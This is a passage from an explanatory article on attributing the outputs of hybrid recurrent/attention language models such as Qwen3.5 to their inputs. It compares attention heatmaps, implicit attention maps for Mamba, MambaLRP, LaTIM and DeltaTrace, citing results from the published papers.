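In the mango example, a heatmap of the reader would highlight the dictionary entry, correctly showing where the answer came from. It wouldn't show that "mango" in the question, or in the start of the answer, directed attention there. This is the route through the weights again, but here the token's influence passes through the recurrent state before it reaches the query. A heatmap of an earlier attention layer might highlight the question, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

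Attention therefore looks like a good guide to retrieved facts, at least in these simple lookup tasks. The value followed the attention cache in every model, and the reader in Qwen3.5-9B put 83% of its attention on the right entry. But the choice of layer for the heatmap matters. When the researchers removed the recurrent layers just before the reader, its attention to the right entry fell to 6%, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the value. In Qwen3.5-27B, several groups of recurrent layers guide different attention layers, so a heatmap from one layer would show even less of the process.

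The evidence that attention is a poor guide to instructions is less direct, because Afendulev and colleagues measured what the model could do after a reset, not the attention weights on the instruction. A heatmap might still highlight "French", since the attention layers can read the word well enough to name the language. The heatmap would then correctly identify the word as important, even though most of the word's influence on the language of the answer went through the recurrent state. A low weight on "French" also wouldn't mean that the instruction had no effect.

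It is unclear how far this applies to other aspects of a task. The experiments covered the language of the answer and the character the model adopted, and the character results vary between models. No experiment tested instructions such as "summarise this" or "use only the first paragraph", which may require both exact reading and a lasting change in behaviour.

### Attention maps for layers without attention

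One response is to draw a heatmap for the recurrent layers as well. Applying Mamba-2's update rule repeatedly gives

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left(\gamma_{j+1}\cdots\gamma_t\right)\left(k_j^\top q_t\right) v_j.$$

The factor in front of each $v_j$ works like an attention weight, except that it can be negative and the factors don't have to add up to 1. The same kind of expansion turns an LSTM's memory cell into a weighted sum of earlier tokens.

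An early version of these implicit attention maps covered only Mamba's core recurrence. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) added the surrounding steps, including a gate and a short filter that blends neighbouring tokens, and extended the idea to other recurrent designs, such as Griffin and RWKV.

They tested the maps on an image classifier by masking pixels. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, average accuracy fell to 13.3% with the new maps and 17.3% with the old ones, where lower is better. When they masked the least relevant first, it was 47.7% with the new maps and 34.0% with the old, where higher is better. The extra steps matter, and a map of the recurrence alone would leave them out.

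However, an implicit map has the same weakness as an ordinary heatmap. It shows the factors that the layer applied but not which tokens produced them. In Mamba, the gates depend on the input, so a token can affect the output by making the layer forget an earlier token, without necessarily getting a large weight itself.

### Relevance and gradients in Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. In simplified notation, each step computes

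$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input. MambaLRP treats them as constants on the way back. It also halves the relevance that passes through Mamba's output gate, to avoid the same double counting as in attention layers. With these rules, a single backward pass is enough.

They compared it with integrated gradients and with methods based on an early version of the implicit maps. The scores below measure how much better a model performs when the least relevant inputs are removed first than when the most relevant are, so higher is better.

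| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-1.4B | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| Rollout of implicit attention | 0.431 | 0.452 | 2.427 |
| Implicit attention combined with gradients | 0.626 | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

This is poor support for choosing integrated gradients over attention. Across 13 combinations of model and dataset, rollout of the implicit maps beat integrated gradients in seven, and combining the maps with gradients did so in twelve. Integrated gradients clearly improved on plain gradients, which in these three cases were no better than a random ranking.

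MambaLRP did best while ignoring how tokens change the gates. When the researchers let relevance flow through the gates as well, its score on film reviews with the smallest model fell from 1.978 to 0.577. As in the transformer tests of Chefer and colleagues, covering more routes didn't guarantee a better explanation. But MambaLRP could miss a token that acts mainly by changing what the layer remembers.

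In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) instead split the computation of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 into contributions from individual tokens, and they tested this method on translation, copying and retrieval. All these methods were built for recurrent layers, but a hybrid needs one that works across both recurrent and attention layers.

### Attribution across a whole hybrid

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a method and tested it on Qwen3.5-9B. The method runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the tokens to be explained replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. It then divides the change in the score for the model's original response among the tokens.

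As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the total change, but DeltaTrace computes them from the change in each operation between the two runs. If $P$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values, the change in an attention layer's output is

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V$$

where the bars are averages over the two runs. The second term credits tokens for changing the weights, which a heatmap can't do. In the earlier example where token 2 draws attention away from token 1, with zeros as the reference, this rule gives 0.30 to token 1 and −0.20 to token 2. Those are the same as the Shapley values.

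For Gated DeltaNet, DeltaTrace follows changes in the keys, values, queries and gates back through every update of the state. Several of these can change at once, so it divides the effect among them in one order, then in the reverse order, and averages the results.

With this shortcut, the scores depend on how the network carries out a calculation. Suppose the output is $abc$ and all three inputs go from 0 to 1. If the network computes $(ab)c$, the rule gives 0.25 to $a$, 0.25 to $b$ and 0.5 to $c$. If it computes $a(bc)$, $a$ gets 0.5 instead. Integrated gradients gives each input a third in both cases. DeltaTrace's advantage is that it needs only two forward runs and one backward pass.

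On Qwen3.5-9B, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with one other method, FlashTrace, on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better on nine tasks. It also found more of the annotated evidence on every task that had annotations. It selected all the supporting sentences for 95.8% of 48 questions that required combining facts, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. The masking test uses the same end-of-sequence marker as DeltaTrace's reference, which probably gives DeltaTrace an advantage.

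None of these studies ran integrated gradients on a hybrid. Liang and colleagues discuss it only as related work, and the models in the MambaLRP comparison had no ordinary attention layers. The method could be applied to a hybrid because gradients pass through both kinds of layer, though its many runs would take a lot of compute on a long prompt. An instruction such as "answer only in French" would be a good test, since the resets have already shown which memory carries most of its effect. Integrated gradients could estimate the total influence of "French" on the response, but isolating the part that passes through the recurrent state would still require an intervention like the ones Afendulev and colleagues used.
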